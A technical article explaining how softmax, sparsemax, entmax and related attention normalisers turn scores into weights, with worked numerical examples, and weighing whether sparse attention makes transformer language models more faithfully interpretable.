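# Sparse and dense attention normalisation in neural networks, and their effect on interpretability

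## Attention weights and what it means to interpret them

Attention is an operation that lets a neural network use information from other items in a sequence when it computes the representation of one item. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Attention was first added to recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrence and introduced the transformer, a translation model in which only attention carries information between positions. Most large language models are based on that design.

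For each token, attention computes a row of weights, one for each token it may draw on. The weights are never negative, add up to one, and are easy to draw as a coloured grid over the text. Many researchers have read such grids as a record of which words a model used. Some have also replaced the standard function that produces the weights with functions that set many of them to exactly zero, partly hoping to make the record easier to read.

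### From scores to a weighted sum

The network multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. To update a token, the network takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to. The dot product is a single number that is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of entries in the key to get the score. They do this because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and when scores are large, the next step operates in a range where the network hardly learns.

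The next step applies the normaliser, the function that turns a row of scores into attention weights. The head's output for the token is then the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The usual normaliser is softmax, which raises a constant to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.5, 1 and −1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. A softmax weight is always above zero, however low the score. An alternative, sparsemax, chooses the weights closest to the scores, subject to the weights being non-negative and summing to one. Here it gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third token is outside the support, the set of tokens with weights above zero.

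Language models that generate text also use a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity so that their weights are zero. This prevents the model from using the next token while it is learning to predict it. Every such model therefore has zeros in its weight maps, whatever its normaliser, so "dense" here means that every *permitted* token has a weight above zero, and "sparse" means that some permitted tokens have a weight of zero.

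### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A transformer runs this computation many times. The original model had six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder, with eight heads per attention layer. Each head had its own query, key and value matrices, and therefore its own map of weights. A feed-forward network follows the attention heads and processes each position separately. Information can pass between tokens only through the heads, which is why their weights attract so much interest.

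*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these parts in the way that most later work on circuits assumes. Each position has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. In the original description of the transformer, the heads' results are joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so one can study each head's contribution separately.

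A single head also consists of two circuits. Its query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a token. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that make errors because of this division. If a head attends back to an earlier "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the OV circuit receives only "keep" and has no access to the word just before the prediction. A map of this head's attention weights would show a strong link from "in" to "keep", but not that the head makes "mind" and "bay" more likely.

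### Three things called sparse

Researchers use "sparse" for three different properties of a model, and they often cite results about one as support for claims about another.

Attention weights are sparse when the normaliser sets some of them to exactly zero because their scores are low. Sparsemax produces sparse weights, and so does alpha-entmax, a family of normalisers that runs from softmax to sparsemax and beyond. From here on, "sparse" without qualification has this meaning.

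Sparse attention in the engineering sense saves computation by leaving out pairs of tokens. Vaswani and colleagues already proposed restricting each position's attention to a neighbourhood of fixed size. For a text of 10,000 tokens, a neighbourhood of 100 cuts the computation in an attention layer by a factor of 100, but information from a distant token then needs many layers to arrive. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) gives this saving as the motive for such designs and easier interpretation as an additional idea. These methods matter for interpretation wherever they set weights to exactly zero, but a neighbourhood rule does so without regard to content, so its zeros carry little information about what the model found relevant. Top-k selection, which keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens and normalises over those, is closer to sparsemax because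 its zeros depend on the scores.

Sparse parameters are different from sparse attention weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their parameters at zero ("weight" there means a learned parameter, not an attention weight). The parts needed for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with comparable training loss. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters can be explained individually. These results are not evidence about sparsemax, because a weight-sparse model can use softmax and have fully dense attention weights. Other methods make neurons or learned features sparse, so that few are active at once. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,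 2026) treats feature-sparse, weight-sparse and attention-sparse training under separate headings.

### The hope, and two gaps in it

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a "side benefit" that attention might make models more interpretable, and they printed maps in which some heads appeared to follow the grammar of a sentence. Three years later, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called visualising attention weights the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. The reasoning is that the output is a weighted sum, so tokens with larger weights contribute more to it.

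Exact zeros seem to make attention weights easier to interpret because they leave fewer weights to read. In a decoder with six layers of eight heads, reading a text of 1,000 tokens under softmax and a causal mask, each head has 500,500 weights above zero, and the whole model has about 24 million. If each head kept at most ten nonzero weights per token, the total would fall below half a million. That is still far too many for anyone to read, but each token's weights in a given head would form a short list. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) write in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that earlier work was motivated by the idea that sparse weights would trace a decision to a limited number of items.

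*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, on the addition of two-digit numbers. One is standard, and the other is trained with a penalty that favours sparse attention. Both add correctly, but the standard model spreads its attention widely, and its maps suggest no procedure. In the sparse model, the first layer attends to the two digits that belong together, and the next layer attends to the carry only when there is one. This is close to the best case imaginable for interpreting attention, however. A single head per layer leaves few other routes for information, and addition has a known procedure that readers can recognise in the map. They have no known procedure to compare with the maps of a large language model.

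Two steps in this reasoning do not always hold. The first is the assumption that a weight on a position is a weight on the token at that position. This is true in the first layer, but in later layers the weight is on whatever the residual stream has accumulated at that position. For example, Abnar and Zuidema use the phrase "the key to the cabinets", where a model must predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After one or two layers, the vector at "cabinets" may already hold information from "key". A head in the third layer could then give "key" a weight of exactly zero, attend only to "cabinets", and still pass on the fact that the subject is singular.

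Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer on this task and compared its attention weights, averaged over heads, with a measure of how much each input word mattered. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other four.

The extent of the mixing depends on the model and how it is measured. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied BERT, a twelve-layer language model from Google, and used gradients to estimate how much of each internal vector comes from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last, yet a simple learned mapping recovered the right token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. The vector at "cabinets" can therefore still be identified as "cabinets", even though most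 of what influences it comes from other positions. Meister and colleagues' central objection to sparse attention is that, because of this mixing, attending to only a few internal vectors need not mean drawing on only a few words.

The other step fails because a token's contribution also depends on the vector that its weight multiplies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write a head's output as a sum of terms, each the product of an attention weight and a transformed value vector, and note that analysts had been looking only at the weights. In the earlier example, the three tokens had softmax weights of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. If the first token's transformed value vector has length 0.1 and the third's has length 2, the first adds a vector of length 0.06 to the sum and the third adds one of length 0.10, so the token with the smallest weight contributes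 more than the token with the largest.

In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the lengths of value vectors typically vary by about 22% around the average within a head. This variation does more than add noise to a weight map, because it is partly systematic. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage and often receives very large weights, tends to have short value vectors where its weights are large. A weight map also omits the vectors' directions and what they represent. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and even a dominant vector may carry grammatical number, position or a feature that has no name.

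An exact zero is easier to interpret than a small weight, because a token with zero weight adds nothing to that head's sum, whatever its value vector contains. The zeros are therefore the most reliable part of a sparse attention map, although they exclude only the vector at a position, not the word that was originally there. Nonzero weights are as hard to interpret as they are under softmax.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

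Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the standard terms for judging explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A map of attention weights can be plausible without being faithful. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show her.

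They also warn against using people's performance as a test of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would have nothing to do with the model's computation, but users would soon make better decisions because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible.

Three coloured words look more like a reason than a thousand faintly tinted ones, so sparse attention is easier to read and perhaps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations from a model designed to be interpretable need the same tests as any others. They also think that no simplified explanation can be strictly faithful, and call for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with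 Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process and must test faithfulness through proxies. These proxies make different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

### The main methods

A weight map, the grid of attention weights for one head or for an average of several, is the method that needs the least computation and the one whose faithfulness is disputed. Researchers usually check it against a measure of feature importance, which is how much each input token affects the output. Gradient measures calculate how strongly the output responds to a very small change in a token's embedding. Removal measures delete a token, or replace it with a placeholder as Abnar and Zuidema did, and record how far the prediction moves. Both kinds can misrepresent the model, because a gradient describes only tiny changes and a text with a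 word missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

Other methods intervene inside the network. Ablation switches off a component, such as a head, and measures how much performance drops. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Researchers use these interventions to look for a circuit, meaning a small set of components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task. This is a wider sense of the word than in the QK and OV circuits of a single head. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* illustrates the evidence needed to show that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour. Its circuits could still do their tasks when the rest of the model was pruned, and performance collapsed when the researchers ablated only the circuit.

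An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, the linear effects of learned features on one another and on the output. A feature is a pattern of activation that a separate training procedure has extracted from the model. The effects are linear because of a technique that Elhage and colleagues describe for their attention-only models, which is to run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights fixed. The output of such a model is then a linear function of the input tokens, so it can be divided into a contribution from each token. Because the graph takes the attention weights as given, it shows what the heads moved but doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

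## How softmax, sparsemax and entmax turn scores into weights

In most models, the normaliser turns a row of scores into a point in the simplex, the set of lists of non-negative weights that add up to one. For three tokens, the simplex is a triangle. At a corner, one token has all the weight; along an edge, at least one token has none; and inside, all three have some. Softmax returns only points inside the triangle, whereas sparsemax and entmax can also return points on its edges and corners.

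Suppose a query can attend to four tokens, A, B, C and D, with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −1.0. The main normalisers then give these weights:

| Normaliser | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.549 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.027 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.674 | 0.326 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The sparse normalisers give C and D zero weight and widen the gap between A and B. A has about 1.6 times the weight of B under softmax, 2.1 times under 1.5-entmax and 3 times under sparsemax.

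### One problem, several regularisers

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced sparsemax as the point of the simplex nearest to the scores. That definition looks nothing like a ratio of exponentials. A year later, Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, derived both functions from a single problem. Among all points p of the simplex, choose the one that maximises

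p·z − γΩ(p)

Here z is the row of scores, and p·z is their average weighted by p, which is larger when higher scores get more weight. Ω is the regulariser, a function that is larger for concentrated weights than for even ones, and γ controls its strength.

Without the regulariser Ω, all the weight goes to the highest score. Gradient descent can't train a network with such weights, because they don't respond to small changes in the scores until a different score becomes the highest, when all the weight jumps to it. Niculae and Blondel therefore require Ω to be strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The optimisation problem then has exactly one solution, which changes continuously with the scores.

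With γ = 1, the normalisers in the table correspond to these regularisers:

- Softmax: Ω(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the negative of the Shannon entropy.
- Sparsemax: Ω(p) = ½ Σ pᵢ², half the squared norm.
- Alpha-entmax: Ω(p) = Σ (pᵢ^α − pᵢ) / (α(α − 1)), the negative of the Tsallis entropy, a family with one parameter, α.

Under the squared norm, putting all the weight on A in the example gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The softmax weights are more even but agree less with the scores, and they give about 1.38. The sparsemax weights give about 1.56, the maximum over the simplex.

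The choice of regulariser also explains the zeros. At the best point, moving a tiny amount of weight from one token to another cannot increase the total. For every token in the support, its score minus the slope of the regulariser at its weight must therefore equal the same constant. For softmax the slope is log pᵢ + 1, and solving for the weight gives the familiar formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

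With softmax, the logarithm of a weight falls without limit as the weight approaches zero, so giving a token its first bit of weight always increases the total, however low its score. For sparsemax the slope is pᵢ, which is zero when the weight is zero, so nothing offsets a score below the constant and that token's best weight is zero. In *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses*, Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2018) worked out in general which entropies produce sparse weights, and proved that this property is closely connected to a margin, meaning a finite lead at which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight.

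### Temperature

Softmax divides every score by the temperature, γ, before taking exponentials. A higher temperature makes the weights more even, and a lower one makes them more concentrated. At a temperature of 2, the example's weights are 0.415, 0.323, 0.169 and 0.093. At 0.5, they are 0.715, 0.263, 0.020 and 0.002. At 0.1, A has a weight of 0.993 and C has about 0.000000015, which is still not zero. Computer arithmetic can round such a small number to zero, but a more precise number format would preserve it.

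Sparsemax can give all the weight to a single item at a temperature above zero. Martins and Astudillo proved that this happens when the temperature is no larger than the gap between the highest score and the next one. A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, so sparsemax gives A all the weight at a temperature of 0.5.

Lowering the temperature of softmax is not a substitute for a sparse normaliser, and it can ruin training. In *MultiMax*, Zhou, Fritz and Keuper (2024) compared softmax temperatures in an image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark. Accuracy was about 80% at every setting from 0.5 to 10, but only about 5% at 0.1. They attribute the drop to a poor learning signal. Training can also change an attention head's effective temperature, because doubling its query matrix doubles all of its scores, which is equivalent to halving the temperature.

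### The sparsemax threshold

Finding the nearest point of the simplex means minimising the squared distance between p and z, which expands to ‖p‖² − 2p·z + ‖z‖². The last term does not depend on p, so the task is the same as maximising p·z − ½‖p‖², the problem above. The slope condition then says that every token in the support has the same difference between score and weight. With τ for that difference, the solution is

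pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold, τ, from every score and sets any negative result to zero. The tokens that keep a nonzero weight are called the support. Because the weights must add up to one, τ is found by adding up the scores in the support, subtracting one, and then dividing by the number of tokens in the support.

This seems circular, since the threshold depends on the support and the support depends on the threshold. Sorting the scores solves the problem, because the support always consists of the highest-scoring tokens and only their number is unknown. Martins and Astudillo take the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th highest score exceeds the sum of the k highest scores. In the example:

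- For k = 1, 1 + 2.0 = 3.0, which exceeds 2.0.
- For k = 2, 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.0, which exceeds 3.5.
- For k = 3, 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which does not exceed 3.7.

The support is A and B, the threshold is (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Rearranging the test gives a rule that is easier to apply to a weight map. A token is in the support if the gaps between its score and each higher score add up to less than 1. B is 0.5 behind A, so it is in the support. C is 1.8 behind A and 1.3 behind B, a total of 3.1, so it is out.

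Sparsemax gives a token zero weight when the gaps between its score and each higher score in its row add up to at least 1. Four tokens with scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 all have positive weights, because the gaps for the lowest add up to only 0.6. But if 200 tokens tie for the highest score and another scores 0.01 less, its gaps add up to 2 and its weight is exactly zero. The difference in weight is also small, since each of the 200 tokens has a weight of only 0.005. Even so, the zero doesn't mean that the token is irrelevant to the head.

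### Entmax, between the two

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, looked for functions between softmax and sparsemax and found them by using the Tsallis entropy as the regulariser. The slope condition now gives

pᵢ = max((α − 1)zᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ is again the number that makes the weights add up to one. At α = 2 this is sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it becomes softmax.

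At α = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so the calculation is to halve the scores, subtract the threshold and square what remains above zero. The halved scores in the example are 1.0, 0.75, 0.1 and −0.5. If the support is A and B, the threshold must satisfy

(1.0 − τ)² + (0.75 − τ)² = 1

The solution below both halved scores is about 0.179, and this is the threshold. C's halved score of 0.1 is below it, which confirms the guess that only A and B are in the support. Subtracting the threshold from A's and B's halved scores gives 0.821 and 0.571, and squaring these gives the weights, 0.674 and 0.326. Because the threshold applies to halved scores, C would need an original score above 0.358 to enter the support, compared with 1.25 under sparsemax. Peters and colleagues gave an exact algorithm that sorts the scores and solves the quadratic equation for each support size until the answer is consistent with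 that size.

For most other values of α there may be no exact formula, and the usual method is bisection. It starts from an interval that must contain the threshold, tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the threshold, so each step halves the possible error. With four tokens and α = 1.5, the interval in this example runs from 0 to 0.5. The first midpoint, 0.25, gives weights that add up to only 0.81, so the true threshold is lower. The next midpoint, 0.125, gives a total of 1.16, so the true threshold lies between 0.125 and 0.25.

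An α above 1 allows zero weights but doesn't guarantee them. In the example, C gets a nonzero weight when α falls below about 1.46, and D does below about 1.29, at which point all the weights are nonzero. A token gets all the weight once its score exceeds every other score by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax. Softmax never gives one token all the weight for any finite difference in scores. When α is between 1 and 2, weights change smoothly as they reach zero, whereas in sparsemax their slope changes abruptly there.

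### How the weights respond to the scores

Training needs the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every weight with respect to every score. For softmax, raising a token's own score increases its weight at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and raising another token's score decreases it at the rate pᵢpⱼ. In matrix form,

J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For sparsemax, Martins and Astudillo derived

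J = diag(s) − ssᵀ/k

where s has a one for each token in the support and a zero for every other token, and k is the size of the support. Peters and colleagues found a formula that covers the whole entmax family. Set sᵢ to pᵢ^(2 − α) for tokens in the support and to zero elsewhere, and then

J = diag(s) − ssᵀ/Σsᵢ

The rates at which A's weight changes with each of the four scores are:

| Normaliser | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D |
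|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.248 | −0.183 | −0.050 | −0.015 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.337 | −0.337 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsemax is linear as long as the support stays the same. Raising A's score by 0.1 therefore moves exactly 0.05 of the weight from B to A. The derivative does not exist where a token enters or leaves the support, but software can use a value from either side.

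Peters and colleagues point out that the Jacobian of sparsemax (α = 2) depends only on which tokens are in the support, so it is the same for weights of 0.99, 0.01 and 0 as for weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In both cases, a small rise in the first token's score increases its weight by 0.5 times as much. Under 1.5-entmax, the multiplier is about 0.09 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Under softmax, it is about 0.01 and 0.25, respectively. Peters and colleagues suggest that values of α other than 2 may therefore give more informative gradients.

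### Training when a token has no gradient

Every entry of the Jacobian that involves a token outside the support is zero. Suppose the correct prediction depends on C. Under softmax, raising C's score increases its weight at a rate of 0.08, so training can gradually correct the head. Under sparsemax, small changes in C's score don't affect the output, so this example gives the head no signal to raise it. The same zeros distort gradient measures of feature importance.

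C may still regain a nonzero weight. The head uses the same query and key matrices at every position and in every text, so corrections that come from other tokens also change C's score and may push it over the threshold, but only as a side effect. Softmax differs partly in degree, because a softmax weight of 0.000000015 has a gradient of about the same size, which is also too small to provide a useful signal.

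Zhou and colleagues name poor gradients as a frequent cause of unstable training with sparse normalisers, but the results of trained models are less discouraging. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent networks to inflect words, such as producing "drawn" from "draw". With large training sets and softmax in the output layer, accuracy was 93.15% with softmax attention, 92.32% with 1.5-entmax attention and 90.98% with sparsemax attention. But with medium-sized training sets, both sparse versions were slightly better than softmax, and when the output layer used 1.5-entmax, the differences between attention types nearly disappeared.

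In transformers, too, the outcome depends on other design choices, such as how word positions are encoded. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues trained language models with a billion parameters in *AdaSplash-2* (2026). With the common rotary position encoding, 1.5-entmax averaged 51.2 on a set of short-text benchmarks and softmax averaged 52.5. With an encoding from *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), which gives half of the heads no information about position, 1.5-entmax averaged 53.1 and softmax 53.0. Missing gradients do not prevent a large model from learning, although we cannot tell from these results which tokens its heads failed to learn to use.

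### Learning alpha

Different heads may need different degrees of sparsity, and a transformer has too many heads to tune each by hand. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, made α a learned parameter of each head. They set α = 1 + sigmoid(a), where a can be any number. The sigmoid function's output is between 0 and 1, so α is always between 1 and 2. Their translation model had six layers, eight heads and three kinds of attention module, so this added 144 parameters.

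Gradient descent on α requires the derivative of the weights with respect to α. Standard software cannot obtain it automatically, because entmax is the solution of an optimisation problem. Correia and colleagues derived a formula by differentiating the conditions that the solution satisfies. For α above 1 and a token in the support,

∂pᵢ/∂α = (pᵢ − qᵢ)/(α − 1)² + (hᵢ − qᵢΣhⱼ)/(α − 1)

where hᵢ = −pᵢ log pᵢ and qᵢ is pᵢ^(2 − α) divided by the sum of that quantity over the support. In the example at α = 1.5, the result is about 0.124 for A and −0.124 for B, so raising α to 1.6 would move a little over 0.01 of the weight from B to A.

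The derivative is zero for C and D. Lowering α below 1.46 would bring C into the support, but the gradient at 1.5 doesn't reflect this. Learning α therefore doesn't solve the problem of missing gradients, though most heads in Correia and colleagues' model moved towards softmax early in training, before some became sparse.

On four translation datasets, the model with learned α scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than softmax on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Correia and colleagues caution that α does not determine how sparse a head is, because the query and key matrices can rescale the scores. Measuring a head's sparsity therefore requires counting its nonzero weights.

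### Variants that stay on the simplex

Some later normalisers add a direct control over sparsity. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed sparsegen-lin, which subtracts λ times the squared norm of the weights from the distance that sparsemax minimises. They proved that this equals applying sparsemax to z/(1 − λ), so λ simply sets a temperature of 1 − λ. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives all the weight to A, while λ = −3 gives weights of 0.525, 0.4, 0.075 and 0. (One sentence in their paper reverses the limits of λ, contradicting this formula.) Bałazy, Struski and colleagues' *r-softmax* (2023) instead lets the user set the sparsity rate directly.

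Top-k selection fixes the number of nonzero weights at k. With k = 2 and softmax over the remaining tokens, A has a weight of 0.622 and B has 0.378. If C's score rises just above B's, C's weight jumps from zero to 0.378, whereas under entmax it would grow continuously from zero. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves et al.) warns that such jumps can make training unstable.

Niculae and Blondel's fusedmax encourages adjacent tokens to have equal weights. Its regulariser adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights. Fusedmax smooths the scores with this penalty and then applies sparsemax. If A, B, C and D are adjacent in that order and λ = 0.5, the smoothed scores of A and B are both 1.5, so each has a weight of exactly 0.5. The map then marks a phrase where sparsemax would mark separate words. This may be easier to read, but because the equal weights come partly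 from the penalty, a reader can't infer that the two tokens matched the query equally well. Niculae and Blondel's oscarmax instead encourages equal weights within groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. They later corrected their paper because its two-step method for oscarmax is only an approximation.

MultiMax addresses the widening gap between A and B. Zhou and colleagues wanted several relevant tokens to share the weight while irrelevant ones get very little, and they showed that no single softmax temperature improves both. They therefore apply a learned function to the scores before softmax, which stretches differences among low scores and compresses differences among high ones. Suppose the function triples differences below a score of 1 and halves those above 1.5. The four scores become 1.75, 1.5, −1.4 and −5, and the weights are 0.549, 0.427, 0.024 and 0.0006. B now has more than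 three quarters of A's weight, and C has about a quarter of its softmax weight. No weight is exactly zero, so MultiMax is dense by the definition used here, although the paper's title includes the word "sparse".

### Weights that need not add up to one

Weights on the simplex must sum to 1, even when no token matches the attention head's query. Some functions drop this requirement and convert each score to a weight separately. The problem that Niculae and Blondel described does not cover these functions.

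ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero, keeps positive ones and divides the results by the number of tokens. The example gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.05 and 0, which add up to 0.925. Whether a token gets a positive weight depends only on its own score, so C keeps its weight however far A is ahead. If all the scores are negative, the head adds nothing. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that dividing by sequence length was important for reaching accuracy comparable to softmax in image models. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) notes that, with this division, the weights add up to roughly a constant as long as the scores stay moderate. *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024) analyses a version in which a threshold other than zero controls how many weights are positive.

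Sigmoid attention converts each score into a number between 0 and 1, but never exactly 0, using the same function that keeps α in range. The example gives 0.881, 0.818, 0.550 and 0.269, which add up to about 2.5. Even a score of zero gives a weight of 0.5, so the total grows with the length of the text. *Implementation of an Adaptive Transformer Accelerator for Accurate Outdoor Localization* (2026) describes two remedies, adding a bias to the scores or dividing the results by their sum. With n tokens, for instance, a bias of −log n turns a weight of 0.5 into 1/(n + 1), so n such tokens have a total weight just under one. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) reports that properly normalised sigmoid attention matches softmax on language, images and speech, and that it is crucial to keep attention outputs from becoming too large early in training.

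Binary gates are another way to get exact zeros. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, each pair of tokens has a gate that opens with probability equal to the sigmoid of their query-key product. The model computes softmax as usual, then sets the weights with closed gates to 0 without rescaling the rest. If only the gates for A and C are open, the weights are 0.549, 0, 0.091 and 0, and the head's output is smaller than before.

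Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at a chosen target. A random choice has no gradient, so the method computes gradients using a smooth approximation. A gate with a low probability still opens occasionally during training, so the model can learn to use its connection if it is useful. This can't happen for a token outside the support under sparsemax, because its weight is exactly zero.

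The same paper argues against top-k selection because it gives every query the same number of connections. After this training, each head in GPT-2 had, on average, far fewer than one open gate per query. No normaliser on the simplex could be this sparse, because it must always give at least one token a positive weight.

### The cost of exact zeros

Entmax can set weights to exactly zero, but plain entmax attention must still compute every score to find the threshold that determines which weights are zero. *DashAttention* (2026) explains that this is why entmax alone does not speed up text generation. It instead applies entmax to chunks of text, then leaves chunks with zero weight out of the more computationally intensive attention step that follows.

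Softmax has a further advantage on graphics processors, where reading from main memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. The widely used FlashAttention programs load the keys and values in blocks, keep a running total for the softmax denominator and never store the full table of scores. Entmax has no such running total, because each attempt to find the threshold needs another pass over the scores.

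*AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) reduced the number of passes by combining bisection with Halley's method, which uses the first and second derivatives to take larger steps. At α = 1.5, the combined method reached machine precision in 3 steps, compared with 23 for bisection alone. For rows of 8,192 scores, the time fell from 36.67 to 2.38 milliseconds. *AdaSplash* also skips blocks in which every weight is zero, but to compute the output it must load the keys at least two more times than FlashAttention does.

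AdaSplash-2 starts from a better first guess of the threshold. It shifts the scaled scores so that the highest is 1, which puts the threshold between 0 and 1. It then counts how many scores fall into each of eight equal bins. Solving for the threshold with these counts gives an estimate that is never above the true value and is less than one bin width below it. For the four scores in the example, the estimate is 0.108 and the true value is 0.179. One or two steps usually correct the difference.

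Gonçalves and colleagues report that a training step with AdaSplash-2 is at least as fast as one with FlashAttention-2 when more than about 60% of the blocks contain only zeros, and more than twice as fast at very high sparsity. They ran the comparison on a single A6000 GPU, for which FlashAttention-2 is the reference program, and did not include FlashAttention-3, which targets newer hardware. Each block covers 64 queries and 64 keys, and a single nonzero weight makes it count as full. Scattered zeros may therefore leave a reader fewer weights to inspect without making training faster.

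These gains are for training, and in April 2026 Gonçalves and colleagues left an optimised program for running trained models to future work. A month later, *EntmaxKV* (2026) proposed a method for generating text with entmax models. The method relies on a token contributing only if its scaled score is above the threshold.

| Function | Exact zeros | Adds up to one | What sets the size of the support | Computational cost |
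|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | Yes | Always all permitted tokens | One pass for the denominator; FlashAttention |
| Sparsemax | Yes | Yes | Leads between the scores | Sorting or a search for the threshold; AdaSplash-2 |
| Alpha-entmax | Yes, for α above 1 | Yes | Leads between the scores, and α | Search for the threshold; AdaSplash-2 for training |
| Sparsegen-lin | Yes | Yes | Leads between the scores, and λ | Same as sparsemax |
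| Top-k softmax | Yes | Yes | The chosen k | Selection of the k highest scores, then softmax |
| Fusedmax | Yes | Yes | Scores, token order and λ | Smoothing step, then sparsemax |
| MultiMax | No | Yes | Always all permitted tokens | Softmax plus a simple function of each score |
| ReLU divided by length | Yes | No | Number of scores above a fixed threshold | One operation per score, with no sum over the row |
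| Sigmoid | No | No, unless rescaled | Always all permitted tokens | One operation per score; FlashSigmoid, 17% faster than FlashAttention-2 when running a model on H100 processors |
| Binary gates on softmax | Yes | No | Learned gate probabilities and the penalty on open gates | Softmax plus one random choice per pair of tokens in training |

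## What can be proved about information flow

Softmax gives every permitted token part of a total weight of one, so each token added to a text reduces the weight of all the others. Suppose one token leads the rest by a score gap of g, and the other n − 1 tokens have equal scores. The leader's weight is then

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

If one token's score is g = 5 above the scores of all the others, which are tied, softmax gives it a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.015 among 10,000. Its weight is always 148 times that of any other token, but among 10,000 tokens the others together have almost all the weight. A weight of one half requires a lead of 4.6 among 100 tokens and 9.2 among 10,000. A reader who ignores weights below 0.05 would therefore notice this token in the 100-token text and miss it in the 10,000-token text, although it matches the query equally well in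 both.

### Why softmax weights must spread

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every softmax head spreads its attention thinly if the input is long enough. If the scores of n tokens all lie within a range of width δ and the temperature is 1, each weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so for a fixed δ every weight approaches zero as n grows.

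The rest of the proof shows that δ is bounded. A model with a finite vocabulary has a finite set of input vectors, which is bounded. A feed-forward network is a continuous function, so it maps a bounded region to another bounded region. An attention head takes weighted averages, which lie within the convex hull of the vectors being averaged. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded however many tokens there are, and so do their dot products.

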